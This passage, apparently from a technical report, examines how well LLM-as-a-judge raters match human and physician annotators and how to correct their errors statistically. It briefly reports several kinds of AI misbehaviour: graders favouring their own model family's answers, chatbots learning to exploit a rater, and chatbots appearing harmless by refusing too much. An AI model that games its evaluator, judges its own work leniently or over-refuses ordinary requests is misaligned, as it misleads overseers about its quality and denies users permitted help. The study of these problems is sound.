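A model counts as "human-like" if its *z*-score is between −1 and 1, and "super-consistent" if it is above 1, meaning it agrees with people more than they agree with each other. Twenty-three models were human-like and four were super-consistent.

Three annotators form only three pairs, so the standard deviation rests on three numbers. If one annotator had been careless, the human kappas would have been further apart and more models would have counted as human-like. The cut-off of one standard deviation also isn't based on how much harm errors would cause. Qwen2.5-32B counted as human-like with a kappa of 0.753, compared with 0.801 between people, and the method provides no way to tell whether that gap matters.

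Han and colleagues acknowledge that high agreement could mean a super-consistent model is more accurate than individual people, or that it misses subtleties that make people disagree. Low scores are also ambiguous. Llama 3 70B, from 2024, was super-consistent, while OpenAI's newer GPT-5 chat model fell short of human-like. We can't tell from the benchmark whether GPT-5 made more mistakes or noticed things that the annotators overlooked.

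### What a pass justifies

The tests justify different decisions:

| Test | Decision that a pass supports |
|---|---|
| Non-inferiority in accuracy | Replacing people on similar items, at a known maximum loss |
| Individual equivalence index | Letting the AI rater take one person's place on any individual item |
| Alternative Annotator Test | Using the AI rater instead of hiring one more annotator of the same kind |
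| Equivalence test by He and colleagues | Adding one AI rater to a large group of people |
| *z*-score by Han and colleagues | Shortlisting models for a proper test |

Only the first compares the AI rater with the truth. The others mostly concern replacing one person, but developers often want to replace the whole panel. In the earlier example, three people were each right 90% of the time, and their majority was right on 97.2% of items. Replacing all three with an AI rater only as good as one of them would raise the error rate from 2.8% to 10%.

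### Setting a margin from the cost of errors

A developer can find the upper limit for the margin by dividing the saving per verdict by the cost of an error. Suppose a human verdict costs 50 cents, an AI verdict costs one cent, and a wrong verdict costs $20 on average in complaints, rework and harm to users. The saving is 49 cents, and 0.49 / 20 is about 2.5%. If the AI rater makes about 2.5 more errors per 100 replies than staff do, the errors cancel out the saving, so the margin should be below 2.5%.

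By the same calculation, an ε of 0.2 on yes/no labels allows the AI rater up to 20 more errors per 100 items than the person it replaces, if the other annotators are right. The lawyers in the first section cost nearly $16 per judgment. Replacing them with an AI rater that makes all 20 extra errors makes financial sense only if a wrong judgment costs less than about $80.

Missing a bad reply and blocking a good one usually do different amounts of harm, so each error needs its own margin. Suppose a chatbot writes a million replies a month, of which 20,000 are bad. If the developer will let users see at most 400 more bad replies a month than they do now, the margin for sensitivity is 400 / 20,000, or two percentage points. If it will block at most 4,900 more of the 980,000 good replies, the margin for specificity is half a percentage point. With *d* at 20%, the sensitivity test alone requires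 about 3,100 bad replies.

Some mistakes are too serious to average with the rest. To be 95% confident that the AI rater misses no more than one in 1,000 replies that encourage suicide, the developer has to test it on about 3,000 such replies and find no misses.

Small losses can also add up over successive updates. If each new version of an AI rater only has to come within three points of the previous one, five updates could lower accuracy by up to 15 points without any version failing its test. The developer should therefore compare every version with human raters.

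## Published claims that AI labels equal human labels

The best-known claims that AI labels are as good as human labels rely on simpler comparisons than these tests. Most compare an AI rater's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other. The result depends heavily on which items the researchers counted, how they treated ties and uncertain cases, and how well the people agreed.

### GPT-4 and MT-Bench

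*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made an early and influential claim that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, "the same level of agreement between humans". The paper introduced MT-Bench, one of the benchmarks in the 21-rater study.

Six models answered 80 questions, each with a follow-up. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then judged which of two answers was better or called a tie. The researchers compared GPT-4 with individual people instead of a pooled human label, so their figures can be turned into the individual equivalence index:

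| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question, ties left out | 85% | 81% | −4 points |
| Follow-up, ties left out | 85% | 82% | −3 points |
| First question, ties included | 66% | 63% | −3 points |
| Follow-up, ties included | 66% | 67% | +1 point |

The headline figure leaves out ties, which removes more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. It also removes some of GPT-4's mistakes, because GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders and Zheng and colleagues counted contradictory verdicts as ties. In a separate test with pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts only 65% of the time.

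With ties included, agreement falls from "more than 80%" to about 66%, but GPT-4 still agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. Random verdicts would agree a third of the time, so 66% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.49, near the top of the range the 21-rater study found for much newer models.

The researchers did not set a margin. If every vote were independent, the 90% confidence interval for the index on the follow-up questions would run from about −2.6 to +4.6 points, so GPT-4 would pass with a five-point margin but not a three-point one. The real interval is wider, because all the votes concern the same 80 questions.

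A cheaper method, in which GPT-4 scores each answer separately and the higher score wins, did worse. With ties included, its verdicts matched a person's 60% of the time on the first question and 59% on the follow-up, three and eight points below the agreement between people. Zheng and colleagues still used separate scores for the benchmark's published results, partly because the method looks as good as direct comparison when ties are left out.

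Many of the comparisons were also easy, which raised the agreement rate. The six models ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training in following instructions. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones. Zheng and colleagues did not publish the same breakdown for pairs of people, so it is unclear whether GPT-4 agreed with people as often as people agreed with each other when the models were closely matched.

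When a person disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them GPT-4's reasoning. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. This suggests some human votes were careless or uncertain. But the researchers re-checked only the disagreements and didn't show people another person's reasoning for comparison, so we can't conclude from the 34% that GPT-4 was more accurate.

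Zheng and colleagues also point out that they studied helpfulness and largely neglected safety, so their results only weakly support using AI labels of harm.

### Comparing the trained models

Preference labels are used to train chatbots, so another way to test the labels is to evaluate the resulting chatbots. *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google paper, trained one set of models on human preference labels and another on labels from PaLM 2, then asked people to judge the results.

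People preferred the model trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels in 50% of comparisons on summaries and 52% on helpful dialogue. In a third task, they rated 88% of its replies harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels and 64% for the model before this training.

Medical researchers similarly distinguish studies of a test's accuracy from trials that follow patients after they take it. A trial is stronger evidence that using the test helps patients, because it includes everything that happens between the test result and the patient's outcome. In the same way, this experiment is stronger evidence than MT-Bench that AI labels are useful for training.

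Agreement alone would have given a different impression. The researchers tested the reward models on human preferences that they had held back from training:

| Task | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 79.3% | 74.2% | 5.1 points |
| Helpfulness | 76.0% | 67.8% | 8.2 points |
| Harmlessness | 72.1% | 69.7% | 2.4 points |

Reward models trained on AI labels agreed with people less than those trained on human labels on all three tasks, yet people liked the resulting chatbots at least as much. This may be partly because the held-out labels used to measure agreement came from the same source as the human training labels, and so shared their quirks. On harmlessness, the human labels may have been worse than the AI labels.

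The direct check of the labels was less convincing. PaLM 2 agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs, and the researchers compared this with an earlier estimate of 73% to 77% for agreement between people. But they tested PaLM 2 only on pairs where the human annotator was highly confident, while the human estimate was for the dataset in general, so the comparison probably favoured PaLM 2.

Comparing finished models also has limits. A chatbot can be harmless because it refuses too much, which the harmlessness rating would not reveal. The researchers also relied partly on AI judgment to select the models, including those trained on human labels. They shortlisted four versions of each model by reward, then chose which one to test using a language model's verdicts and their own inspection.

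### Why a tie is not equivalence

The researchers found that the win rates of 50% and 52% were not significantly different from 50%. This doesn't show that the models were equally good.

If the 50% win rate on summaries had come from 500 prompts, its 90% confidence interval would be about 46% to 54%. A developer who had decided beforehand to accept any win rate above 45% could call the AI-label model non-inferior, but one who required 48% could not. The AI-label summaries were also slightly longer, and adjusting for length lowered the win rate to 47%. With 500 prompts, the interval would then start at about 43%, and the model would fail both requirements.

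More seriously, the experiment was not very sensitive to label quality. Another run used labels from the smallest version of PaLM 2, which agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs and picked the same position 56% of the time when the two summaries were swapped. People preferred the resulting model to the untrained one in 68% of comparisons, against 71% with labels from the largest version. The difference was not significant (*p* = 0.07).

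Medical researchers face the same issue when they compare two treatments. They call a trial's ability to detect a poor treatment assay sensitivity, and without it, a tie provides little evidence about a new treatment. The experiment could clearly distinguish trained models from untrained ones, but it could not reliably distinguish good labels from mediocre ones. In another comparison of two models, better labels produced a significantly better model, though the researchers caution that two models are too few for a firm conclusion.

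Models can also tie while making different mistakes. The researchers noticed that the model trained on human labels sometimes invented details, such as the age of a post's author, while the model trained on AI labels wrote more run-on sentences. They compared accuracy, coverage and coherence on 70 examples and found no significant difference, but with so few examples they could have detected only a large one.

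A survey of the statistics of this kind of training, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), still cites the experiment as evidence that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue. The survey treats how bias in AI labels affects later training as a key question. The Google researchers advised "extreme caution" in fields such as medicine and law, where they consider trained human experts the gold standard.

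### Grading medical answers

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* recounts how developers soon extended AI feedback from preference labels to evaluations and to rewards based on lists of criteria. For HealthBench, a prominent example released in 2025, OpenAI worked with 262 doctors to write 5,000 medical conversations and about 48,000 criteria for judging replies to them. GPT-4.1 decides whether a reply meets each criterion.

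The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reported OpenAI's finding that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors about as well as doctors agreed with each other. The finding is based on 60,896 physician judgments, with agreement measured by macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "met" and "not met". The F1 score for "met" is twice the number of items that both raters mark as met, divided by the total number of "met" marks from the two raters. The score for "not met" is calculated the same way.

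*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports an overall macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) gives ranges of 0.572 to 0.706 between the model and physicians and 0.569 to 0.730 between physicians.

These figures make agreement look higher than it is, because a rater that guessed at random, marking "met" as often as physicians do, would score 0.5. If GPT-4.1 marks criteria as met about as often as physicians do, a macro-F1 of 0.709 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.42. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases and marked 77% of criteria as met, which gives a kappa of about 0.36 between two physicians. GPT-4.1 therefore seems to agree with a physician at least as well as another physician would, but agreement between physicians is low.

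Borgohain and Mariathas examined why physicians disagreed. Differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their labels, and 82% came from neither the physician nor the criterion. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas real medical uncertainty had no effect. Better-written cases might therefore raise agreement between physicians somewhat, and GPT-4.1 would then have to meet a higher standard. Most cases had only two physician judgments, so when those differed, the data can't show which was right.

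The validation set also differs from the benchmark in that the physician judgments cover 34 "consensus" criteria that apply to many conversations, while most of the benchmark's 48,000 criteria apply to only one. This difference is important in *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which graded medical answers from Google's AI Overviews using GPT-4.1 and 41,180 HealthBench criteria, 85% of them written for a specific conversation. The study also repeated the check against physicians on 3,000 items, but these were HealthBench replies and consensus criteria, not AI Overviews.

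OpenAI then used the grader to support a stronger claim, that its models GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians. The replies in the physician check came from models, so the check can't show whether GPT-4.1 grades physicians' replies equally well. GPT-4.1 also graded its own replies in this comparison. OpenAI acknowledged that the comparison is also limited because doctors don't normally write chat-style answers.

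### Grading professional work

OpenAI made a more modest claim about its automated grader for GDPval, a benchmark of work from 44 occupations. Experts compare a model's work, such as a spreadsheet or legal memo, with a human professional's, and each comparison takes more than an hour on average. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) reported in *GDPval* that the grader, built from GPT-5, agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time.

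These are not ordinary percentages of matching verdicts. A verdict counts as 1 if the rater prefers the model's work, 0 if they prefer the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. If *H* is the expert's verdict and *A* the grader's, agreement on an item is

1 − |*H* − *A*|.

A tie therefore gets half credit against either preference. A grader that tossed a coin would score 50%, and one that called everything a tie would score at least 50%. Experts score 20.8 points above 50% and the grader scores 15.7 points above it, so the gap of about five points is roughly a quarter of the experts' margin.

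Even a 50% baseline is too low when one side usually wins. Experts rated GPT-4o's work better than the human's only 12.5% of the time. If ties were rare, a grader that always chose the human's work would agree with the experts on nearly 88% of GPT-4o's tasks. For GPT-5, which won 39% of the time, the same grader would agree with them on about 61%. Patwardhan and colleagues indeed found that agreement, both among experts and between experts and the grader, was highest for the weaker models.

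The grader did worse on work from capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to evidence that models favour their own answers. OpenAI would most want to grade this kind of work when it develops a new model, and the 65.7% average overstates how well the grader does on it.

The figures, including the 65.7%, also exclude 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader could not grade them reliably. Some required internet access or programming languages other than Python, and others involved sounds that it could not interpret. Patwardhan and colleagues disclosed the exclusions, so a user can send the excluded tasks to people.

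Expert verdicts are noisy here too. When other experts re-examined the tasks that GPT-5 had lost, 23% of their ratings favoured GPT-5's work. Some of the grader's disagreements with experts are therefore not mistakes, although nobody has shown how many.

### A close match that never says "unsure"

*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the fairest comparisons so far. Five language models answered 3,800 medical questions from German students' flashcards. Physicians and nine AI raters marked each answer as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they couldn't judge it. All ten physicians marked the answers to 200 of the questions.

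On those 200 questions, the best AI rater, Gemini 3 Flash, had a kappa of 0.694 with the physicians' majority verdict. The average physician had a kappa of 0.709 with the majority of the other nine. The 0.709 figure is a fairer benchmark than the average kappa between two physicians, 0.612, which would have made the AI rater look better than the physicians.

The confidence intervals were 0.619 to 0.754 for Gemini and 0.668 to 0.746 for the physicians. Philipp and colleagues note that overlapping intervals do not establish equivalence. If the two estimates were independent, the 90% interval for the difference would run from about −0.08 to +0.05, so Gemini would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.1 but not one with a margin of 0.05. Gemini and the physicians judged the same questions, so a paired analysis might give a narrower interval.

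Gemini was also the best of nine raters, and, as in TASTE, picking the top scorer favours raters that got lucky. The next best, GPT-5.4 Mini, reached only 0.616. Most of the nine were small or fast models, and the researchers used the lowest reasoning settings available, so stronger models might do better. Combining raters hardly helped, as the best majority vote of five models beat Gemini alone by 0.001, even though the researchers chose the panel on the same 200 questions.

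The physicians and the AI raters differed most in how often they abstained, which kappa doesn't reflect because the calculation leaves out abstentions. The median physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini never abstained, and five other AI raters abstained on at most about half a percent of answers.

The hardest group contained 800 answers. A typical physician would decline to judge about 110 of them, and a hospital or developer could pass those to a specialist. Gemini gave a firm verdict on all 800. This makes its kappa somewhat more impressive, since its less certain verdicts counted too. But a developer who replaced physicians with Gemini would lose a warning about which verdicts not to trust.

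Philipp and colleagues also tested for self-preference. Five of the raters had also written answers, and four of these marked their own answers 8 to 16 percentage points more favourably than raters from other model families did. Gemini 3 Flash, which had written no answers, favoured those of an older Gemini model. Some of this apparent preference may be general leniency, because the researchers did not subtract how generously each rater marked other answers.

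### A study that tested its own AI rater

Researchers often use AI raters to show that a change has made a model safer. In *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, Afrasyab (2026) examined how much such a result depends on the rater. The change was an instruction to list the evidence the model has and what is missing before answering a medical question. Four models each answered 300 questions with and without the instruction.

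The main AI rater, GPT-5.4-nano, judged whether each answer was overconfident and unsafe. By its verdicts, the instruction lowered the share of unsafe answers from 49.3% to 24.7%. Afrasyab then had Claude Sonnet 5, a rater from another company, judge the same answers. Its verdicts also showed an improvement, but of only 13.1 percentage points instead of 24.7.

Across 3,534 answers, including some from additional experiments, GPT-5.4-nano rated 1,147 unsafe that Sonnet rated safe, while the reverse happened only 15 times. Comparing the two AI raters can't show which is right, so three physicians reviewed samples of the answers without knowing which model or prompt had produced them or how either AI rater had rated them.

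On a balanced sample of 120 answers, the physicians rated 6.7% unsafe, while GPT-5.4-nano rated 44% unsafe. On another sample, two physicians agreed with Sonnet on all 46 disputed answers that they could judge. Afrasyab had excluded the third physician's ratings of this sample because that physician rated 87.8% of the 90 answers unsafe and gave nearly identical reasons for 79 of them.

These samples contained too few unsafe answers to measure sensitivity, so Afrasyab assembled a third set of 72 answers, with more cases where information was missing or where the prompt had pushed the model to commit to an answer. Afrasyab selected them without using either AI rater's verdicts, because choosing answers that GPT-5.4-nano had already flagged would have inflated its measured sensitivity.

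The physicians could judge 66 of the 72 answers, and a majority of them considered six unsafe. GPT-5.4-nano caught all six, but it accepted only 33 of the 60 safe answers, a specificity of 55%. It might be useful for finding answers that a person should check, but its verdicts are a poor estimate of how many answers are unsafe.

With a specificity of 55%, the rater would flag 45% of answers even if none were unsafe, yet it flagged only 24.7% of those written with the new instruction. Its false-alarm rate must have been lower on those answers than on the review set. Some of the apparent improvement in the main result may therefore come from fewer false alarms rather than fewer unsafe answers, which would also help explain why the effect measured with Sonnet was smaller.

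The sensitivity estimate is uncertain because the rater was tested on only six unsafe answers. It caught all six, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 61% to 100%. To show with 95% confidence that the rater catches at least 90% of unsafe answers, physicians would have to identify 29 unsafe answers and the rater would have to catch them all. If unsafe answers were as common as in the enriched set, physicians would have to review about 320 answers to find that many.

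Afrasyab also tested whether the instruction reduced accuracy on questions with enough information for a diagnosis. The share of correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%, and for Gemini 3.5 Flash it fell from 75% to 17%. A developer who looked only at the safety score would have missed this drop. However, another AI rater produced these figures, and no physician has checked them.

### How common such checks are

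Few studies test their AI raters this thoroughly, even in medicine. The MedJUDGE review by Li and colleagues covered 49 healthcare studies that used AI raters. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the median number of experts in the other 36 was three. Of all 49 studies, 36 did not test for any bias. Only three tested for position bias, two for self-preference and one for a preference for longer answers. None examined whether the rater's judgments stayed stable over time.

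The practice is spreading much faster than one might infer from these numbers. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, used broader criteria and found 134 studies: seven from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. OpenAI's models served as raters in 90 of them. In studies that compared the raters with experts, agreement was often moderate to strong but varied considerably between tasks.

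The MedJUDGE review reports agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 for structured tasks, such as checking clinical documentation, and 0.47 to 0.71 for complex reasoning. These ranges are only a rough guide because the studies used different measures. They may also be too high, because they come only from studies that tested their raters.

Shared errors are a particular concern when the rater and the system it judges come from the same model family. Of the 49 studies, 27 used only GPT models as raters.

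### When ranking models is enough

Developers can reasonably object that these standards are too strict for many uses. Patwardhan and colleagues call OpenAI's GDPval grader experimental, say they do not consider it "a full substitute" for experts, and still recommend human comparisons. They offer it because it is faster and cheaper, and a research group that can't afford experts may otherwise have no way to use the benchmark.

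A grader that only ranks models also doesn't need to be as accurate as one that judges individual pieces of work. Experts preferred GPT-5's work to a professional's 39.0% of the time and o3's 35.2% of the time. If a grader reversed 30% of these verdicts at random, the apparent win rates would be 45.6% and 44.1%. The gap would shrink from 3.8 points to 1.5, but GPT-5 would still be ahead. Detecting the difference would take about six times as many comparisons, which is practical when each one no longer takes an expert an hour.

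This defence holds only if the errors affect all models equally. If the grader favoured o3's style enough to add two points to its win rate, o3 would come out ahead, and more comparisons would only make the wrong ranking look more certain. The self-preference in the German clinical study was several times larger than two points.

In Afrasyab's study, the difference between the two AI raters varied greatly depending on which model they were rating. GPT-5.4-nano judged 54 percentage points more of Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers unsafe than Sonnet did, but less than five points more of Grok 4.3's. Correcting every model's score by the same amount would therefore leave the comparison between models distorted.

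The defence is strongest for large differences between models from one developer. On HealthBench, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60 and its older GPT-4o scored 0.32, a gap that modest grading errors are unlikely to explain. The defence is weaker for o3's lead over xAI's Grok 3, which scored 0.54, because an OpenAI model did the grading. A developer who wants to rely on a lead that small should have people judge a sample of replies from both models and check whether the grader's errors differ between the two models.

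None of these studies fixed a non-inferiority margin before comparing the AI rater with people. They differ more in the other standards they meet:

| Claim | AI rater and humans | Standards met | Standards missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 on MT-Bench (Zheng and colleagues) | 85% vs 81% without ties; 66% vs 63–67% with ties | Compares individual people on the same benchmark; separates easy and hard pairs | Headline leaves out ties; no human figure for hard pairs |
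| AI labels for training (*RLAIF vs. RLHF*) | Win rates of 50% and 52% against the human-label models | People judge the result of using the labels | A tie reveals little about label quality |
| HealthBench grader (Borgohain and Mariathas) | Macro-F1 of 0.709, similar to physicians | Large number of physician judgments | Covers only 34 shared criteria; physicians often disagree |
| GDPval grader (Patwardhan and colleagues) | 65.7% vs 70.8% | Compares individual experts; discloses weak spots | Less reliable on strong OpenAI models; excludes 12 tasks |
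| German clinical answers (Philipp and colleagues) | Kappa of 0.694 vs 0.709 | Fair human benchmark; tests self-preference and abstention | Too uncertain to show equivalence; best rater never abstains |
| Unsafe medical answers (Afrasyab) | Sensitivity 100%, specificity 55% | Blinded physicians; enriched set; second AI rater | Only six unsafe answers in the enriched set |

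## Partial replacement and correction with human labels

An AI rater that can't replace people on every item may still replace them on some. It may also give accurate totals or useful training data if people label enough items to correct its errors.

### Deciding only the clear items

In triage, the AI rater decides the clear items and passes the rest to people, so the developer needs a way to tell which items are clear before anyone has judged them. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) used the rater's own confidence. The rater compares two answers and gives a confidence between 0 and 1, and its verdict counts only if that confidence reaches a threshold. The researchers call this selective evaluation, and the share of items the rater decides is its coverage.

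The developer sets the confidence threshold using a validation set labelled by people. Suppose the set has 500 pairs and the AI rater must match the human majority at least 90% of the time. The rater's confidence clears a strict threshold on 300 pairs, and it disagrees with people on 20 of them, or 6.7%. The developer can be 90% confident that the true disagreement rate is below about 9%, so this threshold passes. A looser threshold covers 360 pairs, with 30 disagreements, or 8.3%. The upper limit is then 10.5%, which exceeds the 10% allowed, so the developer keeps the stricter threshold. The rater then labels 60% of items, leaving 40% for people.

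Jung and colleagues start from the strictest threshold and lower it step by step until the upper limit exceeds the target. They prove that this gives the promised agreement with a probability the developer chooses, here 90%, if the validation set is a random sample of the items to be judged. When the threshold was based only on observed disagreement, with no allowance for chance, GPT-4 met a 90% target on summaries of online posts in 47.5% of 1,000 random splits of the data. With the full procedure, it met the target in 90.8% of them.

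Coverage falls as the agreement target rises. On the same summaries, coverage in *Trust or Escalate* fell from 96.0% at a target of 70% to 77.9% at 80%, 55.7% at 90% and 28.9% at 95%. Raising the target from 90% to 95% would increase the share left for people from 44% to 71%.

Coverage also depends on how well the confidence figure predicts agreement. The two obvious measures are the probability the model gives its own answer and the confidence it states when asked. When GPT-4 Turbo judged chatbot answers, both were far too high, and each differed from actual agreement by about 22 percentage points on average.

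Jung and colleagues' alternative, Simulated Annotators, prompts the model for a verdict five times, each time with five labelled examples from a different human annotator. The confidence is the average of the five predictions, so it drops when they disagree. This reduced the gap to 9.5 points. But giving the examples random labels also reduced it, to 11.3 points, so most of the gain on this dataset seems to come from varying the prompt, not from imitating real people.

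A developer can also chain several raters. Jung and colleagues started with a small Mistral model, passed the items it was uncertain about to GPT-3.5, and passed those that were still uncertain to GPT-4. On chatbot conversations with an 80% target, the chain covered 77.6% of items at about a fifth of the cost of having GPT-4 judge every item. The models are old, but the procedure works with any rater that gives a usable confidence score.

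Someone still has to judge the items on which the AI rater abstains. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) warn in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that abstaining can bias comparisons between models if a rater abstains more often on good answers than on bad ones, or the reverse. A developer who dropped those items would then be comparing chatbots on an unrepresentative set.

Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, tried a more cautious division of labour. On one task, rating summaries of computer code, a language model replaced one annotator on half of that person's items, which were chosen by the model's confidence. Agreement among the raters did not change significantly, though this doesn't show that it stayed the same. At least three people rated each summary, so this saved at most about a sixth of the human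 work.

### Confident mistakes

The promised agreement rate is an average over all the replies the rater decides. Suppose an AI rater is confident about 600 of 1,000 replies and agrees with people on 560 of them, or 93%. The other 40 could all be replies with a wrong drug dose that the rater approved. The rater would still meet a 90% target, and no person would see them. Raising the confidence threshold would not help if the rater is as confident about these replies as about the easy ones.

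A target for overall agreement is especially weak when bad replies are rare, because a rater can meet it by approving everything. For triage, the developer should instead limit the share of unacceptable replies that the rater confidently approves, and measure that share on replies that people have judged unacceptable. If the rater confidently approves none of them, the developer needs at least 45 such replies to be 90% confident that the share is below 5%, and at least 230 to be 90% confident that it is below 1%.

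The mathematical guarantee also no longer holds if the items in use differ from those in the validation set. Jung and colleagues tested one such change by setting thresholds on conversations with some chatbots and applying them to conversations with others. The raters still met their targets more than 90% of the time, with slightly lower coverage. This suggests that thresholds can carry over to new chatbots within one collection of conversations, but not that they carry over to new subjects or to chatbots that have learned to exploit the rater.

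### Correcting a measured rate

Sometimes a developer needs only an overall figure, such as the share of a chatbot's replies that are unacceptable. The AI rater's individual mistakes then matter less, because the developer can subtract their expected effect.

An AI rater flags two groups of replies: the unacceptable ones it catches and the acceptable ones it flags by mistake. The observed rate is therefore

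sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In an earlier example, a rater that flipped 10% of its marks at random marked 14% of replies unacceptable. Its sensitivity and specificity were both 90%, so the corrected rate is (0.14 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.04 / 0.80, or 5%, which is the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. It corrects the overall rate but doesn't identify which of the flagged replies are really unacceptable.

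The denominator shrinks as the rater gets worse, which magnifies any error in the observed rate. Here is what happens when the true rate is 5%:

| Sensitivity and specificity | Observed rate | Effect of a one-point error in the observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% each | 14% | 1.25 points |
| 75% each | 27.5% | 2 points |
| 60% each | 41% | 5 points |
| 50% each | 50% | No estimate possible |

At 50% each, the rater is guessing, and it would report 50% whatever the true rate was.

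Errors in the estimated specificity can distort the corrected rate even more when bad replies are rare. Suppose the developer estimates specificity from 200 acceptable replies, of which the rater accepts 180. The 95% confidence interval for specificity is about 85% to 93%. If the rater flags 14% of all replies as bad, the corrected rate could be anywhere from zero to about 9%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. If *θ* is the true rate, *p* the observed rate, and *Se* and *Sp* the sensitivity and specificity, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

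[*p*(1 − *p*)/*N* + (1 − *θ*)² *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)².

*N* is the number of items that only the AI rater judged, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of acceptable and unacceptable items in the validation set. Collecting more AI ratings shrinks only the first term. When *θ* is small, the second term is usually the largest, so the developer should use most of the human labels on acceptable items.

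In simulations with 200 human labels and a rater with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, Lee and colleagues' 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals from the uncorrected ratings almost never did, except at a few values of the true rate. The method also removed most of the bias when GPT-4.1-mini estimated how often each of six chatbots beat its rivals. But the corrected intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to rank chatbots of similar quality.

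### Error rates from another case mix

The correction still works if bad replies become more or less common, as long as sensitivity and specificity stay the same. It can fail if the kind of bad reply changes, because sensitivity can change too. The rater in the section on spectrum bias caught 80% of bad replies when most were blatant and 50% when most were subtle. Suppose its specificity is 95% and 10% of replies are bad. When most of the bad replies are subtle, it flags 0.5 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 9.5% of all replies. A developer who still assumes a sensitivity of 80% would calculate (0.095 − 0.05) / 0.75 and report 6% instead of 10%.

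Estimating the error rates separately for each type of item can reduce this problem. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an estimator that allows error rates to differ between types. The developer still needs human labels for items of each type, including any type that has only recently become common.

### When human labels alone are better

A developer who already has human labels could ignore the AI rater and calculate the rate from those labels. Lee and colleagues worked out when this is more precise. If sensitivity and specificity both equal *q* and the supply of AI ratings is unlimited, the corrected AI rate has the lower variance only if the true rate is within

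√(1/2 − 1/(4(2*q* − 1)²))

of one half. At 90% accuracy, that means true rates from 17% to 83%. Below about 85%, the corrected rate is never more precise. For a true rate of 5%, the AI rater would need a sensitivity and specificity of about 96%.

Lee and colleagues tested seven AI raters on chatbot comparisons. None was accurate enough to beat using human labels alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another set of comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

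### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, does not require estimates of sensitivity and specificity. It takes the AI rater's average over a large set of items, then adds the average difference between human and AI labels on a random sample:

estimate = AI average + average of (human label − AI label).

Suppose an AI rater prefers a new chatbot to the old one in 58% of 10,000 comparisons. People and the AI rater then both judge another random sample of 400 comparisons. People prefer the new chatbot in 52% of these, and the AI rater prefers it in 57%. The human rate is 5 percentage points lower, so the corrected estimate of how often people would prefer the new chatbot is 58% − 5 = 53%.

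The variance is

Var(AI label)/*N* + Var(human label − AI label)/*n*,

where *N* is the number of items with only AI labels and *n* the number with both. If people and the AI rater disagree on 15% of the 400, the 95% margin of error is about 3.9 points, compared with 4.9 for the human labels alone. To get the same precision without the AI rater, people would have to label about 635 comparisons. The AI ratings alone would have a margin of only one point, but around the wrong figure.

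The method can also lose precision, because the difference between two noisy labels may vary more than the human label does. A weighted version prevents this by averaging the estimate with the plain human result and giving the AI ratings less weight when they are less informative. The table compares the margins of error from 400 randomly chosen human labels, an AI rater with 90% sensitivity and specificity, and unlimited AI ratings:

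| Method | True rate of 5% | True rate of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.1 points | ±4.9 points |
| Rate correction | ±3.7 points | ±3.7 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.0 points | ±3.1 points |
| Weighted version | ±1.8 points | ±2.9 points |

Prediction-powered inference needs a random sample of the items the developer wants to measure. If the validation set instead contains equal numbers of good and bad replies, and the rater is right on 90% of each, its errors in the two directions cancel out. The average difference between its labels and the human ones is then zero, so the estimate for a chatbot with a true rate of 5% stays at the rater's uncorrected 14%. The rate correction would still give 5% with this validation set, as long as the rater's error rates are the same in real traffic.

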